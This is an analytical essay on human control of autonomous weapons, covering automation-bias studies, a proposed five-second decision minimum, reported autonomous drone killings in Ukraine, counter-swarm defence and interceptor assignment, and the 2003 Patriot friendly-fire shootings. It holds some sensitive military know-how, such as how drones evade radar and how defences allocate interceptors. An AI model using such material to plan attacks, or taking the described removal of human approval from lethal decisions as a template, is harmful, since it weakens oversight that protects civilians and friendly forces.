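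On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets changed their answers after advice of any kind a little over half as often as the public did (6.5% against 11.6% in the main comparison, or 14% against 23% in the descriptive tables). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education helps, which is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, cadets got 77% right. The public got 52%, about what guessing between two answers would achieve, so they had good reason to take advice.

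Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues call this well-calibrated trust, but they varied the accuracy of the advice independently of that description, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Trust based on testing is sensible only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, and an operator under attack can't check whether they do.

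The effect of time pressure itself is not entirely clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts had a time limit for half of the images in each round. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. That 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, so the rate must have been higher among those where the AI was wrong. But some experts might have changed their answers in the second round even without the AI.

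The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their mistaken estimates were further from the truth. AI help still improved accuracy overall. Rosbach and colleagues note that one earlier study found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. If an operator can approve an attack with one press but needs three screens to refuse it, the interface encourages approval.

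Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the other studies used online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as they can and have little stake in the results. A trained air-defence operator has a lot at stake, but with 40 tracks on the screen they must also work as fast as possible, so it isn't obvious which group they would resemble.

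None of these percentages transfers directly to a weapon, but the 40-drone scenario shows how much such errors would matter. Suppose an operator who looks at the friendly aircraft wrongly accepts the label "hostile" one time in ten. A single operator on the loop would then have an 11% chance of saving the aircraft. Perfect judgment would raise that only to 12.5%, because the operator could still reach only five of the 40 tracks. With eight operators, the chance is 90%, and the remaining risk comes entirely from their judgment. More people or earlier detection would therefore help a lone operator much more than training against automation bias.

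Human operators can also wrongly refuse shots at hostile drones. If the eight operators do this 5% of the time, about two of the 39 hostile drones get through.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, proposed a U.S. law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to receive notice. The rule would not cover defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay.

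ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time helps little. It describes five seconds as the lower end of the range in which judgment is possible, and says operators also need training and displays that explain a recommendation.

Part of the evidence comes from a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. ARI also cites a Canadian military report on tools for telling friend from foe. Drivers already know what cars and lanes are, and mostly have to work out where everything is and how fast it is moving. An operator has to work out what an object is, whose it is and whether attacking it would be right, often from a symbol on a screen. That probably takes longer than the times measured in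 driving studies.

ARI's paper also states that at ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootings of 2003, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. If so, the paper's own figure of five seconds is too short. The paper also treats it as established that automation bias grows when people have less time, but the pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure without being misled more often.

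It is also unclear what happens if the person does nothing for five seconds. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation, with a human in the loop, to become the default, but it also says the five seconds preserve some possibility of intervention, which would fit a human on the loop. A statute would have to specify which it requires.

In the 40-drone scenario, the exemption for defence would probably matter more than the five-second minimum. The defenders have 50 seconds, so they could comply with the minimum. If the drones flew faster than about 55 metres per second, the window would shrink below five seconds and the defenders would need the exemption. Whether a system counts as "time-critical" therefore depends on the attacker's speed and the radar's range on the day, and a military that wanted to avoid the rule could classify all its air defences as time-critical.

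The case for a minimum is stronger for attacks on targets that aren't about to strike anyone. A drone circling above a parked vehicle can usually wait. At 30 metres per second it flies only 150 metres in five seconds, and that delay is worth accepting for a chance to notice a mistake. Even if commanders used the waiver often, they would have to tell Congress each time that they had removed the person from the decision.

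An operator needs information as well as time to disagree with the machine. One who has only a symbol and the word "hostile" has no basis for contesting the label, however long they have to decide. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, argues that people must be able to understand and contest what a system does, and warns that operators can remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt it.

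The proposal's most serious gap is that it sets a minimum delay but no minimum level of attention. If one operator faces 40 five-second windows at once, every engagement satisfies the rule, yet the operator has an eighth of a second for each. Congress could close this gap by requiring five seconds of one person's undivided attention for each target. Forty targets would then require 200 seconds of attention, or four operators if all the decisions had to be made within 50 seconds.

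## Swarms in exercises and in combat

Demonstrations have put 100 or more drones under one person's command. Combat reports from Ukraine describe much smaller autonomous groups, and the reports that give a number put it at ten drones or fewer. None of these cases resembles 40 targets arriving within 100 seconds, but they are still the best guide to which parts of an attack people have handed over to software, and why.

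A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control at most five vehicles, even perfectly autonomous ones. By 2015, researchers at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station, although the drones did little computing of their own. Better chips allowed more onboard computing, and in late 2016 the U.S. military launched about 100 small Perdix drones from F-18 aircraft. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by Robert Tollast of the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts this history. Both tests were about controlling many drones at once and did not settle who should choose targets.

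### Swarmer's small groups

Ukrainian units use software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, to attack Russian positions with groups of drones. In 2025 The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they had done so more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. This is the best evidence that a swarm has been used repeatedly in combat, though it comes from one newspaper's reporting.

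A hundred missions with three to eight drones each come to between 300 and 800 drones, a small number beside the hundreds of thousands that Ukraine uses every month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tollast writes that neither side has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.

It is less clear which decisions were left to Swarmer's software. The Cipher Brief describes drone units of this kind as having humans "almost entirely out of the loop", but it doesn't report who picked the targets. Ukraine officially says it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. If the units followed that policy, a person chose each target and the software coordinated the drones that attacked it. One human decision could then cover up to eight engagements.

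The main attraction of swarms is probably that they need fewer people. According to CSIS, a typical strike mission involves a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the explosives, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that flies a package of eight drones could free most of the pilots without changing the commander's job.

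Tollast calls this "single operator, multi-platform" control. The term fits most current systems better than "swarm" does, but it only describes how many people steer the drones. A force could use this arrangement whether a person or software chose the targets.

Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organization CNA, doubts that such groups are swarms yet. He told The Cipher Brief that the chips, the battlefield data and the experiments all exist but haven't yet been combined. His test is whether the group can adapt and still attack when something changes on the ground. Three drones sent against a fixed target such as a trench may never face that test.

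### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Two easily confused stories about autonomous killing in Ukraine circulated in August 2026. One concerns a Ukrainian test in 2024, and the other a Russian attack in July 2026.

Many readers learned of the Ukrainian test from Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, published in Small Wars Journal on 17 August 2026. The article repeated a claim from *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, which New Scientist had published on 10 June. The claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

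Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) retells his account, in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". Nobody had a connection to them or could see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and the reported result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

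People chose the area and time of the attack, and the software chose every target. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones would also have attacked a medic or a lost Ukrainian soldier in that area.

The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he benefits if people believe they work. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. Drones that send nothing back also leave no video or operator's log to check. But the claim is awkward for Ukraine, which bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the last stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy made it at an official event. Others there said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. These circumstances make it somewhat less likely that he invented the claim outright, but the articles that repeated it in August cited no second witness.

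The ten drones that Mako calls "a small swarm" may not have been one. If they had no links to each other either, they couldn't divide up their targets, and several could have attacked the same truck. But Kokhanovskyy may have meant only that they had no link to an operator.

Ten drones for a truck and a couple of soldiers might be a good return or a poor one, depending on what else was in the area, which nobody has reported. Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off and mentions an academic who concluded that it must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That is a reasonable guess, but forces also drop experiments for legal and political reasons.

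### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In August, Andrew E. Kramer reported in the New York Times that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

Other outlets, including Meduza in *NYT* (2026) and Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, condensed this into headlines about a "fully autonomous" drone. But according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, operators had directed the drone towards a specific gas station, and the software selected a target only in the last stretch of the flight. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognize propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and never reached them.

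This evidence is much better than the evidence for the 2024 test because investigators could examine wreckage. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that they found no antenna and recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. Without an antenna, nobody could have steered the drone after launch or called it off. The computer is weaker evidence because it could also run software that only navigates. The claim about propane tanks depends on what the Ukrainian officials and outside experts concluded about the software, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

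It is far from certain that a last human check would have saved anyone. A pilot watching live video might have seen the building or the people near it in time to turn away, but whoever launched the drone had already decided to attack a gas station in a city. The investigators' findings also concern a single drone, so they are evidence about autonomy, not swarms.

### V2U and the two statements by CSIS

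In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make two claims that seem to conflict. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U drone. Later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

Both can be true if "autonomous" means something different in each. Bondar and Mande describe end-to-end autonomy as giving a system a goal and letting it plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The Pentagon's directive sets a lower bar, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

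If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone meets the Pentagon's definition, because its software selected the tanks. It falls short of end-to-end autonomy, because people had already picked the gas station. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar also meet that definition and come closer to end-to-end autonomy, although nobody has said how they planned their routes or whether they could navigate without GPS.

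"Fielding" is also ambiguous, since it can mean trying out a few prototypes in combat or issuing a weapon to ordinary units. The Zaporizhzhia case supports only the first meaning. Bondar herself, whom Staples quotes, called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. The CSIS paper uses the stronger wording in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting sooner, where it helps the argument. The sensible reading is that Russia is combat-testing weapons that select some of their own targets, and that no country has equipped its forces with drones that can carry out a whole mission when given only a goal.

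Bondar and Mande don't report how many V2Us Russia has used, describe a particular attack or explain which decisions the software makes. The attack in Zaporizhzhia doesn't provide these details, since both Meduza and Staples illustrate it with photographs of the Molniya, a different Russian drone. The V2U may be the most advanced system in this section, but the evidence for what it does without a person is weaker than the label "fully autonomous" suggests.

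### American tests and plans

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four uncrewed ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky. U.S. European Command had asked whether such vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of its troops. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the vehicles to investigate. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away.

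The vehicles drove themselves and detected targets, and a person controlled the rocket. The lead vehicle also carried a drone that the operator could use to inspect or attack the target. DARPA's Jason Gregory told reporters that the vehicles don't fire until a human gives the order, according to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

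The basic facts aren't in much doubt, since DARPA published its own account and a video. But the test made approval easy, because the operator had one target to judge and a ground vehicle can stop and wait for an answer, which a fixed-wing drone can't do. DARPA planned a further test for December to get soldiers' opinions of the system.

In another test, in Sweden, software chose the target, a decision that DARPA reserved for the operator. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reported that a drone had selected a target and bombed it using a map that a person had drawn in advance.

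The Pentagon also wants one person to direct many more kinds of vehicle, and its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program is meant to develop software that lets a single operator command a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea. The program began in January 2026 as a challenge for companies, and the Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department will publish the results once the challenge is complete. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one person managed, or whether that person approved targets one by one or in batches. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps lead the Pentagon's work on drones, said that the program "places the operator at the center", which could describe either way of approving targets.

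The planned Autonomous Warfare Command provides no evidence yet about who decides on an attack, because it is an organization and not a weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability.

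Congress must authorize a new unified command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing authorities if it passes no law. The memo's description of the command's mission, building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces at scale, does not mention human approval. If the command succeeds, it will have far more drones for each operator, and approving every engagement will become harder.

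### A bamboo forest in China

In China's best-known demonstration, in 2022, a group of small drones flew through a bamboo forest. The Cipher Brief puts the number at dozens, but the Zhejiang University engineers who built the drones reported ten. People had decided where the drones should go, and the software worked out how to fly between the stalks. There were no targets, so nobody had to decide on an attack.

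The evidence is good for what it covers, since anyone can watch the video. But nobody jammed the drones or shot at them, and the bamboo they had to avoid was stationary. An armed swarm would need to solve the hard problem of flying through clutter without colliding, but the test doesn't show how Chinese forces would divide decisions between people and software.

The Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that China presented at an air show in 2024, can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles. That would let China deliver a large group of drones to a distant target, but those drones could be piloted, follow a script or operate as a true swarm. Tollast warns that some visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan draw on pre-programmed light shows.

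### Which human decision has gone

The table separates four decisions that people often lump together.

| Case | Piloting | Assigning targets within the group | Final approach | Choice to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Mostly software | Probably software | Not reported | Probably a person |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Software | No sign of coordination | Software | People chose the area, software the targets |
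| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Software | Does not apply | Software | People chose the gas station, software the object |
| DARPA, 2026 | Software | Does not apply, one target | Does not apply, simulated rocket | A person |

People have handed over piloting more completely than any other task in these systems. But the systems aren't typical, and CSIS finds that most uncrewed vehicles still depend on a continuous link to an operator, who flies them and fires. Software that recognizes targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, and Mako writes that flying without a constant link has become fairly common. Neither practice takes the choice to attack away from people if a person has already picked the target.

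Software may also assign targets within a group, but Swarmer is the only combat case covered here that suggests this, and Swarmer's groups are small.

People made at least part of the decision to attack in all of these cases. In Zaporizhzhia and near Chasiv Yar, they chose only a place, and software chose the object or person to hit there. If both accounts are right, people have already left the choice of individual targets to software in combat, although neither account shows that this has become normal.

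Speed didn't rule out human approval in Zaporizhzhia or near Chasiv Yar. In Zaporizhzhia, a perfect radio link would have restored human approval. The target was a gas station, which doesn't move, so a person could have studied it for days and watched the drone all the way in. Near Chasiv Yar, ten operators with such links could have watched ten drones, and the reported results don't suggest that they would have had many targets to judge.

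The more likely reason is that a drone can lose its link to the operator. CSIS notes that jamming, terrain or distance can cut this link for an ordinary drone, and that most drones then crash or drift off course. Software that can finish the attack alone solves this problem, and a drone without an antenna has no command link to jam. But Mako doesn't report whether anyone was jamming near Chasiv Yar, and a designer could also leave out the antenna to save money or weight. Jamming is the best explanation for both cases, but it hasn't been established.

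Jamming also doesn't force anyone to give up human approval. Tollast writes that it isn't technically difficult to have drones change course or return to the operator when they encounter electronic warfare. Drones on the ground or in the air can also relay the signal over longer distances. A force whose drones attack even when jammed has chosen to carry out some attacks without control rather than call them off.

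Attackers can usually wait or send fewer drones at a time, so speed is a bigger problem for defenders, who can't choose when the drones arrive or how many come at once. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukraine in October 2025 alone.

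## Defence against swarms, and what Patriot showed

Defenders face the strongest pressure to drop individual approval, because the attacker sets the pace. It also seems easier to let software fire at drones because they carry nobody, but only if the targets really are drones. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets that their computers had labelled as incoming missiles, killing three airmen.

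### Two minutes to stop a drone

*Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), describes how soldiers from a U.S. Army brigade manually detected, identified and engaged drones at eight bases in the Middle East during a wave of attacks that began in October 2023. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes to do this for each drone.

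Most of the defenders' radars had a range of only four miles, which left less than a minute to respond, but a newer radar had three times that range. Al-Asad Airbase in Iraq had the newer radar and fairly flat ground around it, and its defenders shot down 39 drones in a row. The militias often knew where the radars were. They flew some drones less than 100 feet above the ground and sent others along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing.

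At first, soldiers had to confirm a drone by its appearance or electronic signature before they could engage it. One soldier suggested that waiting for the camera could leave no time to stop the drone. The brigade switched to identifying drones by procedure, which let soldiers fire at an object if it was flying towards the base like a known enemy drone, in airspace closed to American aircraft. The new rule saved time but relied on friendly aircraft keeping to their routes. Soldiers could mistake an American aircraft that strayed from its route for an enemy drone. They could also take a hostile drone in a landing corridor for a friendly aircraft.

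Choosing a weapon and firing it was slow because the soldiers had to watch several separate screens, and their 1990s radar software could require 14 menu selections and clicks before an interceptor launched. At one second each, those steps would take 14 seconds, longer than the ten seconds a person might need to judge a target. Automating them would therefore give people more time for judgment.

The last step, checking the result, also takes time, and a defender can save some of it by firing two interceptors at once. The U.S. Navy fires about two at each incoming missile. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, both miss 9% of the time. Firing the second only after the first misses would give the same protection with an average of 1.3 interceptors, provided there is time for the second shot.

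On 28 January 2024, a single drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 at Tower 22, an outpost on the border between Jordan and Syria. According to the final investigation, the radar had detected the drone, but the crew in the loop held fire because they dismissed the signal as too far away, too slow, or "possibly birds or trash".

The attacks on the brigade were too small to show whether large numbers of drones overwhelm human judgment. The largest consisted of five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. At ten seconds per decision, that would keep one operator busy about 1% of the time. The soldiers' main problem was short warning, which better radars would have eased. Pettyjohn and Campbell predict that approving shots one at a time will fail against larger attacks, which is plausible but unproven.

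### Matching interceptors to drones

When several drones approach together, the defender has to decide which weapon to fire at which drone. Mathematicians call this the weapon–target assignment problem. The aim is to minimize

Σ_j V_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

Here V_j is the damage drone j would do if it got through, and p_ij is the probability that weapon i destroys it. The variable x_ij is 1 if weapon i fires at drone j and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon can fire at only one drone. The product is the probability that drone j survives all the shots at it, so the sum is the expected damage.

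Suppose a base has two interceptors and three drones are approaching.

| Drone | Damage if it gets through | Interceptor 1 hits | Interceptor 2 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| B | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 50% |

Sending interceptor 2 at A and interceptor 1 at B gives an expected damage of 4 + 1.6 + 3 = 8.6, even though nobody fires at C. The obvious plan, which sends the better interceptor at the most dangerous drone, has a higher expected damage. With interceptor 1 aimed at A, the best use of interceptor 2 is against C, and the expected damage is 1 + 8 + 1.5 = 10.5.

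If the operator refuses the shot at B because it might be a friendly aircraft, the best plan for the other two drones is to send interceptor 1 at A and interceptor 2 at C, so both interceptors change targets. If the operator had already approved "interceptor 2 at drone A", that approval is useless, and drone C needs a decision that nobody had planned to make. The operator could avoid this by approving only the targets and letting software choose the interceptors, but would then have to judge all three drones, including one that may never need a shot.

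The formula also has no term for the chance that B is friendly, so it leaves out the mistake that human approval is supposed to catch. Designers could add that term, but somebody would then have to decide in advance how much a friendly aircraft is worth compared with damage to the base.

Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, studied a version of the problem in which the defenders keep revising their assignments as detections come and go. Their method replaces the classic formula with a ranking of attackers by factors such as how soon they could reach the protected zone. It also limits how often defenders switch targets, because switching wastes flying time. In simulations of six defending drones against ten slower attackers, the defenders intercepted 99.9% of the attackers with perfect sensing but only 85.6% with uncertain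 sensing.

With an interception rate of 85.6%, a defence would stop all ten attackers in a group only about 21% of the time, assuming each interception is independent of the others. In a separate set of 100 runs, Pandey and Muniraj's full method kept every attacker out 23% of the time. Under those conditions, replacing its assignment method with a greedy one cut this to 7%, while removing its prediction of each attacker's risk made no difference.

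A whole run took about 2.6 seconds to compute on average, so the software could revise its plan many times while a person considered a single target. But every simulated intruder was hostile, so the defenders could miss an attacker or get its position wrong but could never shoot down a friendly aircraft. The study is good evidence for letting software match interceptors to targets that someone has already identified, but it provides no evidence on whether software should identify those targets.

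### The Red Sea and a tabletop war

American ships and aircraft shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones around the Red Sea between November 2023 and January 2025. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS Carney, said that many engagements lasted between nine and 20 seconds. The shortest were too brief for a ten-second human judgment, so the crews must have settled some questions before those attacks began.

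The defence worked well. Only 18% of Houthi attacks caused damage, mostly to commercial ships, and none directly damaged an American warship. But telling friendly tracks from enemy ones took a lot of the operators' attention, and friendly fire brought down an American F/A-18. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that the Navy needs software that can tell the tracks apart automatically. The loss of the jet is also a reason for caution about such software, since it could mislabel a friendly aircraft and lead to another being shot down.

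The Navy used more than a billion dollars' worth of interceptors, often against cheap drones. It normally fires its longest-range weapon first, partly "to give yourself decision space", as retired Rear Admiral Fred Pyle explained. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest saving the expensive missiles and using cheaper, shorter-range weapons against drones. This would help with the shortage of expensive missiles, but each drone would be closer when the ship fired its first shot, leaving the crew less time to reassess, correct a mistake or try another weapon.

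CNAS also ran a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war over Taiwan, when both sides had used up their best long-range missiles. Three American teams planned defences against six scripted Chinese attacks. In one, four groups of five drones arrived at bases in the Philippines a minute apart. Approving each shot would keep one operator busy for 50 seconds of every minute, which is barely manageable. In another, about 220 small drones attacked U.S. Marines on the Japanese island of Yonaguni. One operator would need almost 37 minutes to judge them all.

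Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that defences that deal with drones one by one will eventually fail, because they run out of interceptors or can't re-aim in time. They want AI to help coordinate the defence and microwave weapons to stop many drones at once. The exercise is useful for finding such limits, but it is weak evidence about human performance, because its designers estimated what imagined Chinese drones could do and the players planned a defence rather than approving shots under time pressure.

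### One pulse, many drones

A high-power microwave weapon damages the electronics of many drones at once. Epirus, which makes one called Leonidas, reported in 2025 that a single pulse had disabled 49 drones at a demonstration. A laser has to stay on each drone long enough to disable it before moving to the next.

That pulse was 49 engagements under a single authorization. The operator has to decide whether anything in the beam should be spared, rather than whether each drone is hostile. That may be easier, because in the 40-drone scenario the operator could spend all 50 seconds looking for a friendly aircraft. But unless the beam can avoid that aircraft, sparing it means sparing the drones around it too. The operator also has to consider friendly electronics that don't appear as tracks, such as radios on the ground.

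Microwave weapons reach only a few kilometres, so Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend them as a last layer of defence. If the pulse fails to stop the drones, they are too close for another attempt. A large airbase would need several of these weapons, and China may shield some of its drones against them.

Success in a demonstration is also a poor guide to combat. The Army brigade in the Middle East received several prototype defences that had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in the United States. Every prototype failed against the real Iranian-made drones, and all the brigade's intercepts came from established guns and interceptors. Fortem, which makes drones that catch other drones in nets, has reported five automated intercepts. Even if it made only five attempts, a system that succeeds 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of intercepting all five targets.

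The U.S. military is trying to make its tests of counter-drone products easier to compare. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) describes Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long exercise in Arizona where companies demonstrated their products. JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, now measures the same things for every product and uses AI agents to sort the results. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said the output is "only as good as the data that goes into it" and expected to make buying decisions within days. Common standards should help buyers, but the article gives no interception rates, so outsiders can't tell how well any product handled a swarm. The military also planned a "shoot-off" for lasers and other directed-energy weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide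 counter-drone push*).

### What the Pentagon now wants to speed up

In 2021 the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the rules still required a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2026 guidance focuses more on avoiding delay. In a memo dated 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a corrected version issued on 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

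The two statements mostly concern different approvals. The 2021 statement was about the decision to fire. As Vincent describes it, the 2026 memo deals with administrative steps such as permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews, and the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. Hegseth wants the security approval to take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have passed their tests. Vincent does not report that a weapon may fire without a person.

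The memo could still affect decisions to fire. An operator can overrule a system sensibly only if someone has found out when it tends to be wrong, and safety reviews are one way to learn this. Hegseth keeps those reviews, and sharing hazard assessments through the task force could make them faster without making them worse. But officials must report a refusal as a risk, and Vincent mentions no similar duty to record the risk of approving a system too soon, so an official with doubts has a reason to keep quiet.

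### How Patriot came to fire by itself

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Army's response to the 2003 accidents. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that became operational in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. That made sense at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where it is harder to tell objects apart and friendly aircraft may be flying. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence what the computer did.

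When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step. Patriot hit no friendly aircraft in that war, although Hawley heard of close calls. He thinks the war made the Army complacent. The Army kept using automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience.

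Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the accidents. One of the 2003 investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is judging his own forecast, and he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

### The Tornado and the F-18

The first accident happened early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile, so the battery fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

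Commanders then wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired at anything else. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

This arrangement was in place when electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for a possible engagement, the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the director's batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

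There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Patriot's newer interceptors switch on their own sensor as they approach a target, and this one detected a nearby U.S. Navy F-18. It destroyed the jet and killed the pilot. Hawley believes the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F-18, since their screens had shown a missile. By his count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in the invasion were friendly fire.

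### When a veto is real

The director could have saved the F-18 by leaving the launchers on standby, somebody could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, or an operator could have aborted the interceptor in flight. All of these depended on someone realizing that the track was false or that "ready" now meant "fire".

The standby arrangement was a strong safeguard while it lasted. With the launchers on standby, nothing could fire until a person acted, so the commanders had in effect put a human back in the loop. Their mistake was to use the same action to ready the launchers and to approve firing. A separate control for firing would have let the director ready the launchers and still take a second look before firing.

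The crews' preparation also made them unlikely to veto an attack. Patriot operators had learned to trust the system without question, and their training emphasized what the Army's board called "rote drills" over critical thinking. An operator who has never seen the computer make a mistake in training has little reason to suspect one in combat. Hawley writes that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". He complains that officials consider "positive human control" satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

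Even a well-trained operator may not be ready at the right moment. After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a system that nearly always works and then stepping in when it doesn't. Having an operator supervise an automatic system is therefore a weaker safeguard than requiring the operator to approve each attack, even if the operator has the same information and the same amount of time in both cases.

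The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks to the decision to fire, and taught crews how to question the system's labels. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Similar incidents kept happening in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

Those tests suggest a way to check whether a crew's veto works in practice. Trainers can insert false tracks and friendly aircraft into an exercise and count how many of the wrong engagements the crew stops. If the crew stops few, its veto is nominal. A low number of vetoes in ordinary service is much harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the system rarely errs or that nobody is checking.

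Crews also need to learn from real engagements. Hawley thinks trust should grow gradually, as people discover which situations the system handles reliably. The Navy came closer to this in the Red Sea, where it cut the time needed to analyse an engagement from nearly 40 days to 48 hours. A crew can then hear about a misleading track during the same deployment.

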